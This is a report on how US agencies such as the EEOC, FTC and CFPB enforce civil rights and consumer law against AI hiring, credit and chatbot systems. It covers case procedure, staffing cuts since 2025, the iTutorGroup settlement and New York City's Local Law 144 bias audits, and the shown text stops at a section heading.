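# Agency enforcement capacity and the oversight of AI systems

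## Which agencies enforce US law against AI systems, and how

No US agency has general authority over artificial intelligence. The agencies that already policed hiring, credit, housing and education oversee the employers, lenders, landlords and schools that use AI systems, mostly under statutes older than the commercial internet. To enforce these statutes, an agency has to notice that a decision was unlawful, gather the evidence, prove the violation, make the violator correct it, and later check that the correction was made. Enforcement capacity is an agency's practical ability to do this work, as distinct from its legal power to do it, and agencies with broad powers often have little capacity.

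### The agencies and their statutes

Six federal bodies do most of the enforcement that bears on AI.

| Agency | Main statute | An AI use within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices | A chatbot sold with false claims about what it can do |
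| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Several consumer finance laws, among them the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending | A credit-scoring model |
| Office of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity, in the housing department (HUD) | Fair Housing Act of 1968 | Software that chooses who sees an apartment advertisement |
| Civil Rights Division, in the Justice Department | Several, among them the Fair Housing Act, which it enforces in court | An algorithm that screens tenants |
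| Office for Civil Rights, in the Education Department | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programs that take federal money | A detector that wrongly flags immigrant students' essays as machine-written |

The agencies' responsibilities do not divide neatly. The EEOC also enforces the laws on age, disability and genetic information at work, and the Civil Rights Division's work ranges from policing to voting. The FTC has the broadest jurisdiction, but the FTC Act exempts banks. In a memo on its own powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably about something that matters. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Neither definition mentions discrimination.

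Four of the other agencies deal mainly with discrimination. The CFPB handles it as part of a wider job that includes protecting borrowers and bank customers from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as an employer telling its software vendor to score women lower. Disparate impact does not require intent. The FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* of August 2026 uses the Supreme Court's definition of disparate impact, which is a practice with a "disproportionately adverse effect on minorities" that no legitimate rationale justifies. For example, hiring software might mark down every applicant with a two-year gap in their work history. The rule applies to everyone, but more women than men have such gaps, so it may be unlawful under Title VII if a gap does not predict how well a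 person would do the job. The distinction matters more for AI than for human managers because a scoring model has no motives, and the people who built it may not have meant to discriminate.

### The joint statement of April 2023

On April 25, 2023, the heads of the CFPB, the Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC wrote that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*). They used "automated systems" broadly, for any software that automates workflows or helps people make decisions. They wrote that discrimination could enter through skewed data, models too opaque for even their developers to check, or designs that ignore where customers will use the product. They also noted that the CFPB had already told lenders that a model's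 complexity is no defense for breaking credit law, and that the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

The statement created no new rights or duties, according to its closing note. It served as a warning, which Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, put most bluntly in the FTC press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." A month later, officials from all four agencies told the Associated Press that they were moving staff and money toward the new technology (Lewis, 2023, *Regulators take aim at rapidly developing AI technology to protect consumers*).

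The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed that the agencies needed no new civil rights laws for AI. But its analyst Hodan Omaar objected that the agencies might pursue automated decisions harder than human ones, and so draw attention away from the causes of unfairness. Omaar gave the example of bail, where campaigners want to ban software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, even though getting out of jail depended on money before the software existed and still does. Omaar is right about the legal standard, since Title VII applies the same test to a manager's decision as to a program's. But an agency can apply the same standard to both without giving them equal attention. A biased manager turns people away at one branch, while a biased scoring tool can turn them away at every employer that buys it, so an agency with few investigators may well achieve more by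 investigating the tool.

Federal policy has changed since 2023. The EEOC removed its May 2023 guidance on AI from its website after the change of administration in January 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). When National Law Review contributors tried the agency's AI page in March 2026, they got an error message. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* that the FTC, the CFPB, HUD and the Justice Department have rejected or stepped back from disparate-impact claims. But Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions. Burrows, who signed the joint statement as the EEOC's chair, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that until Congress acts, traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools available against discriminatory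 automated hiring systems.

### Scoring tools, chatbots and agents

Most enforcement so far has concerned narrow scoring tools, which take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a number or a rank. An investigator with access to such a tool can resubmit the same applicants with one fact changed and see how the results differ.

A chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks. Its text varies from one conversation to the next, and the harm may lie in a false claim or bad advice, with no score to compare. Section 5 of the FTC Act has banned deceptive practices since 1938, and it applies to chatbots through what companies lead their customers to expect. In a policy statement released for comment in summer 2026, the FTC relied on that ban to propose that AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs toward ideological ends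 they do not disclose.

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A recruiting agent might search the web for candidates, write to some of them, read the replies and book interviews. It could act unlawfully by not writing to someone, and that person would never learn that they had been considered.

With all three, the developer that builds the system is often a different firm from the deployer that uses it on people. Title VII names employers, unions and employment agencies, so an investigator would look first at the deployer, although the developer usually holds the technical records.

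### How a case begins

Most employment cases start with a complaint. A complaint to the EEOC is called a charge. It is a signed statement that an organization discriminated, and it asks the agency to act. *How to File a Charge of Employment Discrimination* is the agency's guide for workers. A worker must file a charge before going to court, except in equal-pay cases. The EEOC has to deal with every charge it receives. The FTC also collects complaints from the public, but it has no duty to resolve each one and uses them more as information about where to look.

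An agency can also open a case itself. Any one EEOC commissioner may sign a charge without an outside complainant or, at that stage, any proof. Commissioners rarely do so. The median was 14.5 charges a year from fiscal 2015 to 2024, far below 1% of all charges, according to the agency's *Commissioner Charges* page. The yearly counts total 169, and the EEOC filed 8 lawsuits based on commissioner charges over the same decade. The EEOC can also look into age and equal-pay violations through a directed investigation, which needs no charge. The FTC starts most of its cases itself. Its civil investigative demands can require documents, testimony and written answers to questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order firms to report on their practices even where it suspects no violation. If a firm refuses, the commission must ask a federal court to compel it.

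The third way an agency can look inside a firm is supervision, in which examiners inspect firms routinely, without needing a complaint or suspicion. Of the six agencies, the CFPB relies on it most. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners tested credit card lenders' scoring models, some of them built with machine learning, and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. The examiners then built alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and learning algorithm but applying open-source methods for reducing bias. For most of the models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well. They ordered the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves. Examiners also found auto lenders using models with more than a thousand input variables without an adequate process for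 checking whether any were proxies for race or sex.

No rejected borrower could have included that information in a complaint. But the findings, which date from January 2025, do not name any lender or give figures for the disparities, so outsiders cannot judge how large the problem was. The bureau has since removed supervisory reports from its website, according to *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026).

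### One applicant's charge

Suppose a woman named Elena applies to an insurance company for a job as a claims clerk. A scoring tool ranks 2,000 applicants, and Elena, who spent two years at home with a child, gets a rejection by email that night.

The applicant first has to notice that something may be wrong. Title VII doesn't entitle her to specific written reasons for the rejection, as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would if a lender had refused her credit, and her rejection email doesn't mention software. She has 180 days from the rejection to file a charge, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law, according to the EEOC's *Time Limits For Filing A Charge*.

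If she files a charge, the EEOC's guide *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge* says the agency will notify the employer within 10 days and may offer mediation, which usually takes less than three months when it works. The agency may also close the charge early because the law does not cover it, because she filed too late, or because staff think they probably could not determine whether the employer broke the law. It could close a charge about software for that last reason if nobody in the office knows how to test the software.

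The EEOC then investigates. The employer sends a written answer, and Elena has 30 days to respond to it. The investigator can ask for personnel files, interview witnesses, visit the site and issue a subpoena if the employer refuses to cooperate. An investigation takes about 10 months on average; *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*, the EEOC's guide for employers, gives a figure of about 11 for 2023. The average investigation is therefore longer than the 180 days Elena must generally wait before she can ask for a right-to-sue letter, the notice that lets her go to court without the EEOC.

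Then someone must prove the violation. If 1,000 of the applicants were men and 1,000 were women, and the tool passed 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the pass rates are 20% for men and 12% for women, a ratio of 0.6. Under an old rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of disparate impact (the FTC now lists the rule among "suspect methodologies"). A low ratio does not settle the case, because the employer can argue that the score is related to the job and necessary to the business. Elena's side can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well and that the employer refused to use it. Both arguments require someone who can analyze how the tool works. To prove disparate treatment, the investigator would instead look for evidence of intent in emails or in the instructions to the vendor.

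If the EEOC finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer discriminated, it invites both sides to conciliation, an informal settlement process. The agency's lawyers decide whether to sue if conciliation fails. If they decide not to, or if the agency finds no cause, Elena gets a notice and has 90 days to file her own lawsuit.

A successful case brings a remedy, which may include the job, lost wages and an order to stop using the gap penalty. The last step, follow-up, is easy to forget. A retrained model can penalize gaps again through another variable, and only later testing will reveal this. The FTC commits to monitoring compliance with all its orders, and a firm that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, but the agency must first detect the violation and then sue in federal court to collect.

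### Why more staff may not mean more cases

A bottleneck is the stage that limits how many cases an agency can complete, even if it adds capacity at other stages. In an invented example, Elena's regional office receives 600 charges a year about hiring software. Its investigators can assemble the records for 300 of them and its lawyers can carry 50 cases to settlement or trial, but its one statistician can analyze only 30 tools, so the office completes 30 cases.

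Congress now pays for twice as many investigators. They assemble 600 files, but the statistician still analyzes only 30, and the other 570 wait or close without an answer. Hiring a second statistician instead would have raised output to 50, the most the lawyers can handle, so a third would have added nothing. Faster procedures would not raise output either while the statistician is the limit. Littler's *Reported EEOC Procedural Changes May Shorten Employer Response Times*, from a law firm that represents employers, passed on reports that the EEOC would cut the time employers have to respond to charges. In Elena's office, that change would bring files to the statistician sooner, but they would then wait longer to be analyzed.

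Real offices are less rigid than this. Many charges end in mediation or depend on a single witness, and extra investigators speed those up. An investigator who knows which records to request can also save the statistician weeks. But the limit may be one that hiring can't fix. If Elena never suspects the software, she files no charge and the office has no case. If the agency's leaders refuse to bring disparate-impact claims, her case stops at the proof stage no matter how many statisticians they employ, unless someone finds an email that shows intent.

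## Staff and budgets

The real agencies have been shrinking, unlike Elena's invented office, where Congress doubled the number of investigators. The EEOC's 2026 budget pays for about half the staff the agency had in 1980, the FTC planned its smallest workforce since 2008, and the CFPB has asked the courts to let it dismiss more than half of its remaining employees. Those three agencies are independent of any department. The other three enforcers are offices inside HUD, the Justice Department and the Education Department, and you can't tell much from department-wide totals about how many people work on civil rights.

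The EEOC and the FTC publish their staffing by year in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year.

| Agency | Historical high | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC | 3,390 FTE, $124.6 million (1980) | 2,246 FTE, $455.0 million | 1,803 FTE (estimate), $435.4 million |
| FTC | 1,746 FTE, $65 million (1979) | 1,292 FTE, $425.7 million | 1,100 FTE (planned), $383.6 million |
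| CFPB | Opened in 2011 | About 1,750 employees before the cuts | 1,174 employees, with a plan to cut to 556 |

The two highs fall in the first years of the published histories, so earlier peaks are possible. The 2026 figures for the EEOC and the FTC are planned staffing levels. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) estimates 1,803 FTE under the funding Congress enacted. The FTC's figure of 1,100 comes from its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, which requested the same $383.6 million the agency later received. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* listed 1,183 FTE for 2026, but only because the agency had used its 2025 budget as the baseline.

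The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve and has no yearly appropriation. Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026), a law firm's summary of the court case, gives the agency's two 2026 figures, which amount to a cut of 53%. The starting figure of about 1,750, from Leodex's *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's CFPB workforce cuts*, is less certain, but it fits Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), which puts the planned cut at about two-thirds.

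### Full-time equivalents and headcounts

The EEOC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2026 Management Challenges* reports that the agency began fiscal 2025 with around 2,170 employees and expected fewer than 1,700 in fiscal 2026, a drop of at least 22%. The budget documents use full-time equivalents (FTE) rather than headcount, and show a drop of 11%, from 2,027 in 2025 to 1,803 in 2026.

A headcount is the number of people on staff on a given day, whereas full-time equivalents (FTE) measure paid time over a whole year. An agency that loses staff steadily will have a higher FTE figure for the year than its year-end headcount. The federal Deferred Resignation Program widened this gap in 2025 by letting employees resign in advance and keep their pay until a set date, typically while on leave.

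Suppose an EEOC investigator accepted the deferred resignation offer, handed over her charges at the end of April 2025 and stayed on paid leave until the fiscal year ended on September 30. She would add one full-time equivalent (FTE) to the 2025 total, because federal budget rules count paid leave as time worked, but the EEOC could not assign her any charges for the last five months. Headcount is therefore a better guide to how much work the agency could do by the end of that year. FTE, which counts two half-time workers as one, is more useful for tracking spending.

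### Decades of tight budgets

Much of the decline in staff happened years ago. The EEOC lost 1,144 full-time-equivalent positions between 1980 and 2024, under presidents of both parties. Between 2011 and 2018, its funding rose slightly, from $366.6 million to $379.5 million, but its staff fell from 2,505 to 1,968. Automatic cuts took some of its funding in 2013, but for most of those years the budget was flat while the cost of employing people rose.

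Prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the EEOC's 1980 budget of $124.6 million would be worth about $500 million now. After inflation, its funding has fallen by a little over a tenth, while its staff has shrunk by nearly half. The agency's budget per FTE rose more than sixfold, from about $37,000 in 1980 to about $241,000 in 2026. The 2026 budget includes $314 million for pay and benefits, $35 million for rent, and $30 million for the state and local agencies that handle some charges. If these costs keep rising faster than prices, a budget that only matches inflation will pay for fewer investigators every year.

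The FTC's history is less even. In a 2021 letter asking Congress for more money, Consumer Reports correctly said that the agency's capacity had fallen 37% since 1979 while the economy had nearly tripled. Almost all of that fall happened in the 1980s. The FTC's budget was $65 million in 1979 and $66 million in 1989, while prices rose by about 70%, and its staff dropped from 1,746 to 894. By 2024 it had 45% more staff than in 1989. An economy three times as large probably doesn't produce three times as many violations. Still, the FTC's staff in 2024 was a quarter smaller than in 1979, and many of the markets it now polices did not exist then.

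Recent budgets at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show how an agency can become short of staff without anyone ordering staff cuts. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) describes a decade of flat funding, followed by a rise of nearly 40% by 2023 that let the agency hire about 175 people. In 2024 Congress cut the budget by 1%, and an executive order raised federal pay by 5.2% without providing money for it. If the payroll budget is fixed, a raise of that size means the FTC can pay about 64 fewer of its 1,292 full-time-equivalent staff.

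Congress can also stretch an agency by giving it more to do. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites 48 hours after a victim's request to remove intimate images posted without consent, and the FTC has to enforce it. Congress told the agency to spend at least $10 million of its reduced 2026 budget on that law.

### The cuts since 2025

The EEOC lost 219 FTE between 2024 and 2025, although its funding stayed at $455 million. Rising pay explains a little of that drop. The agency's inspector general attributes the staff losses to the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce through deferred resignations, retirements and a long hiring freeze. By 2026 the EEOC's funding was 4% lower than in 2024 and its FTE 20% lower. More than a quarter of the decline in FTE since 1980 took place in those two years.

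The administration now wants to reverse a small part of the decline at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The agency requested $455.45 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of $20.1 million, to fill "key, targeted roles" in enforcement and litigation. Only $7.2 million of the increase is for pay and benefits, and the agency would have 1,850 full-time-equivalent staff, 47 more than in 2026. Technology spending would rise by $4.6 million.

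House Republicans proposed $379.5 million for the EEOC, a cut of $55 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026). The agency spends about $174,000 a year on pay and benefits per FTE, so taking the whole cut from staffing would eliminate roughly 320 FTE and leave fewer than 1,500. The agency could save some of that money elsewhere, but it can't end its leases quickly and has already cut back its technology contractors.

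The CFPB is the clearest case of a deliberate cut, because the administration tried to make it in one step. Trump and other senior officials have called for abolishing the bureau. In March 2025, federal district judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction that halted the firing of more than 1,400 workers, according to Mealey's *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (2026). That August, a three-judge appeals court panel ruled that the bureau could fire up to 90% of its staff. The full appeals court threw out that ruling in December and blocked the firings again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025).

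In March 2026 the administration asked to immediately carry out the smaller plan, which would keep 556 people. On June 19 the full court refused and sent the case back to Jackson to decide whether the new plan and other changes, including changes to the bureau's funding, justify altering the injunction. It set no deadline. The employees' union opposed immediate layoffs but did not oppose sending the case back, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Remands NTEU v. CFPB to District Court* (2026). The order left open how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) calls the fundamental question in the case.

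The injunction has only partly protected the bureau, because employees can still resign. If the starting figure of 1,750 is about right, the CFPB had lost a third of its staff by the time it proposed the smaller plan, although the court had barred mass layoffs for most of that period. In May 2026 the CFPB announced that it would reassign everyone to its Washington headquarters, which Reuters described as likely to drive resignations. Examiners in other cities who test lenders' credit models would have to move or leave.

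### The FTC chairman on 1,100 employees

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has defended both a smaller agency and a larger one. In May 2025 he told a House panel that "we can accomplish the mission with 1,100 employees," as Godoy reported for Reuters. By then 94 people had left that year and 1,221 remained. Ferguson said this was possible because the staff were very good and the agency had moved away from writing rules. He also said that his predecessor, Lina Khan, had hired more people than the FTC could afford.

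The inspector general's account of the unfunded pay raise gives that last complaint some support. But Ferguson had another motive, since he committed the FTC to shrinking "in line with the President's vision" in written testimony quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Less than a year later, the FTC asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 FTE for fiscal 2027. Its budget document shows an increase of $1 million because it compares the request with 2025, but the increase over what Congress provided for 2026 is $43 million. Ferguson told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the agency's lawsuits were expensive and that he needed economists, lawyers and paralegals. Some of the new staff would work on new rules about price transparency, although he had earlier cited a move away from rulemaking as one reason he needed fewer people.

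The two positions are compatible if 1,100 employees were enough for a narrower agenda, which Ferguson then widened. But in the same interview he explained the figures politically. He took the administration's request for $383 million as a sign that Republicans had disliked the FTC they inherited, and the larger request as a sign that the administration liked what the agency was doing now. On that account, neither figure was an estimate of the staff needed to enforce the law.

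The full request would add 83 full-time equivalents (FTE) to the FTC's 2026 plan but still leave the agency 42 FTE below its 2025 level. Antitrust would get 51 of these and consumer protection, which handles deceptive chatbots, would get 32.

### Departures of experienced staff

Staff totals can hide a large loss of experience. If a trial attorney with 20 years at the EEOC retires in June and a new graduate starts in July, the agency's full-time equivalent (FTE) count for the year hardly changes. The FTC's count fell by only 67 FTE, about 5%, between 2024 and 2025. But about 250 employees left the agency in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the usual number, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General. That was close to one in five of the people who worked there at the start of 2025.

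How an agency cuts staff affects which employees leave. The FTC used buyouts, deferred resignation and early retirement, and federal early retirement is open only to people with at least 20 years of service. The inspector general noted that many of the departures were from critical roles. The FTC was slow to replace those who left, bringing in three attorneys between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of that September. By February 2026 it had added one more and was hiring 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. It chose to hire more paralegals partly because they cost less.

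At the EEOC, the number of field attorneys, who take cases to court, fell from 210 in 2023 to 186 in 2024 and 159 in 2025, according to the EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. Measuring from 2023 somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the agency had only 175 field attorneys in 2021 and then hired quickly. If many of those who left were recent hires, the loss of experience was smaller than the loss of staff, but the agency's inspector general reported high turnover in key leadership and management posts at headquarters and in the field. Funding for litigation support also fell, from $3.48 million in 2024 to $2.01 million in 2025, although the annual report's text describes an increase.

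Experience matters in these cases partly because they can last for years. The EEOC sued the trucking company Western Distributing in 2016 over its treatment of workers with disabilities, and the case ended in July 2025, after a jury trial and a settlement. If a lawyer leaves in the sixth year of such a case, a successor will need months to learn what that lawyer knew about the witnesses and records.

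The best reporting on lost experience concerns the Justice Department. In *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They're Federal Prosecutors*, McSwane and Rebala (2026) found more than 50 new assistant US attorneys with less than three years of experience, nearly 20 of whom had passed the bar within the past year. The count is probably too low, because the government redacts the names of Justice Department staff in its personnel data. These lawyers work in the regional US attorneys' offices, not in the Civil Rights Division, so the findings show only that the department as a whole has been replacing veterans with beginners.

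The Justice Department's antitrust division also lowered its requirements. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the division's former chief said before leaving that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile it used to demand, and presented this as good news for young attorneys. It may well be, but new attorneys need training, and the people best able to train them have left.

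The loss of experienced lawyers is also the slowest to repair. Congress could restore the EEOC's 2024 budget in a single vote, and a new administration could lift a hiring freeze in a day, but neither step would replace the experience of lawyers who have tried a large hiring discrimination case.

### How many people could work on an AI case

The totals overstate how many people could investigate a hiring tool or a chatbot. About 15% of the EEOC's 2026 budget goes to complaints from federal employees, which it handles separately from charges against private employers. Its 159 field attorneys, including managers, cover 15 districts, an average of fewer than 11 per district. They handle every kind of job discrimination, from unequal pay to harassment.

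The FTC's 2027 request includes 1,183 FTE, of which 438 would work directly on consumer protection and the rest in antitrust or support. The consumer protection budget has no line for AI. The closest is privacy and identity protection, with 71 FTE and $17.9 million, but that group spends much of its time on other matters. A case about false claims for a chatbot could also go to the 69 FTE in advertising practices, who have other cases too.

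The privacy division has fewer employees than the 71 FTE in its budget line. Through a public records request, Hughes (2025), in *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts*, learned that the division had 48 full-time employees in mid-January 2025 and had lost four of them by late August. Some of the 71 FTE may belong to staff in other offices, and some may be vacancies. The 8% loss was smaller than the agency's overall, but it left 44 people to oversee privacy enforcement at companies across most of the US economy.

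## How unlawful AI decisions come to light

An agency can only examine decisions it knows about, however many investigators it employs, and it learns of most of these from complaints. In fiscal 2025, the EEOC received about 537,000 calls and 94,600 emails from the public, and workers filed 88,201 charges.

But people complain about what they can see. A worker who loses her job usually knows who fired her and what reason he gave, and she can often name a colleague who did the same thing and stayed. Elena, the applicant for the claims clerk's job, doesn't know that software scored her. She never meets the other 1,999 applicants, so she can't know that the tool passed men at a higher rate than women. Even if the insurer showed Elena her score, she couldn't tell from it whether the tool was biased.

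An AI tool that rejects a job applicant at one insurer may also have rejected her at four others. She sees five separate rejections and is more likely to rewrite her résumé than to file a discrimination charge. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore hear far more about firings than about rejected applications, regardless of how much discrimination occurs in each.

### The applicant who applied twice

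iTutorGroup, a group of three linked companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. One applicant entered her real birth date, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent birth date and got an offer of an interview, according to HR Dive, a trade publication that described the EEOC's complaint.

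In May 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had turned away more than 200 people (EEOC, 2022). iTutorGroup denied this but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000, or roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant. It also accepted training and other conditions, but it had stopped hiring American tutors, and the conditions would matter only if it started again (Human Resources Director, *iTutorGroup to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC discriminatory hiring suit*).

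Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described the case as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. This uses the term "AI" loosely, since comparing a birth date with a cutoff takes no machine learning. The alleged rule was also easy to expose because it was so simple. It depended on one fact, the birth date the applicant had typed into a form, and changing that date changed the result.

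### A model with no cutoff

Suppose iTutorGroup had instead trained a model on the records of its most successful tutors, most of them young, and removed the birth date from its application form. The model associates a recent degree and a short work history with success, and it scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The company interviews everyone who scores above 70.

An older applicant who scores 58 could test for age discrimination by reapplying with a graduation date 20 years later. If her score rose to 64, still too low to advance, she would get the same rejection email and conclude that age had nothing to do with it. If it rose to 71 and she advanced, the company could answer that the model was not given anyone's age and that the second application scored higher because it described someone with less experience.

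Age bias in a hiring model would show only across many applicants. If the model passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones, an investigator would have to submit about 300 fictitious applications from each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The company could find the same gap in its own records in an afternoon. An employee with access to those records could too, but would need a reason to look.

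### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to make employers check their hiring software for bias and publish the results. Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after two delays.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

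An employer that meets the definition must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the minimum notice as 10 business days. Candidates may ask for a different assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

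The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's pass rate by that of the most successful group. In Elena's case the ratio was 0.6. If a tool gives scores instead of pass-or-fail decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide disparities among the top scorers. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 65 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

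The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the number. The law's designers expected applicants to avoid such employers, and expected the risk of a federal discrimination case to push firms toward fairer tools.

### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The sample leaned toward firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer emailed later.

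Nobody outside these companies can know whether the roughly 95% with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool at all. It may use one but have decided, perhaps correctly, that the tool doesn't influence its decisions enough for the law to apply. Or it may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

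The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below four-fifths. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding the audits may have been legally prudent. At $1,500 a day, the penalty for a year without posting is at most $547,500 if the city treats each tool as one violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more.

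In a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found only 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the web address of the old one, which erased the earlier results.

Many of the audits also left out applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know, which can change the result. Suppose a tool passed 160 of 400 men and 144 of 400 women, so that the women's pass rate was 0.9 times the men's, but the audit ignored 200 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 200 were women and 40 of them passed, the true ratio would be 0.77. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have hidden a ratio below four-fifths. *Your AI hiring tool passed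 its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that also found tools that passed bias audits but still discriminated by race.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to the vendor's blog post, DCWP received two complaints in those two years. This is consistent with the June 2025 testimony of the agency's commissioner at the time, who told the City Council that it had not received a significant number (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

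The city's 311 hotline was part of the explanation. The Comptroller's staff called it with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls did not reach DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The city failed to log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so it may have lost some real complaints too. Still, a better hotline would help only people who already suspected a tool, and the students' experience suggests that few applicants would come to suspect one.

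DCWP had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The city has not confirmed the violations. A bigger weakness of the exercise is that DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so it inspected the more cooperative employers and left out those that had posted nothing.

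The city's reviewers did not use the workbook they had for these checks or consult the city's technology office, though they could have. Mayuga had told the council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better routing of complaints and live demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 leads. The refusal to study the lack of complaints is hard to defend, because an agency that depends on complaints and receives two in two years needs to know whether employers are complying or applicants are unaware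 of violations.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed and rarely used. DCWP needs no special power to read company websites, though it usually needs one to find out whether an employer that has disclosed nothing uses a tool. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the DCWP commissioner can issue subpoenas.

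Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan, took over the agency at the start of 2026, and WilmerHale warns its clients about his interest in algorithmic decision-making and his new Research and Analytics Division. In May 2026 the agency had 409 employees and authority for 561, the most in its history (Levine, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). His testimony covered the agency's work on delivery pay, hotel fees, debt collection and much else, but did not mention Local Law 144.

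### Commissioner charges and testers

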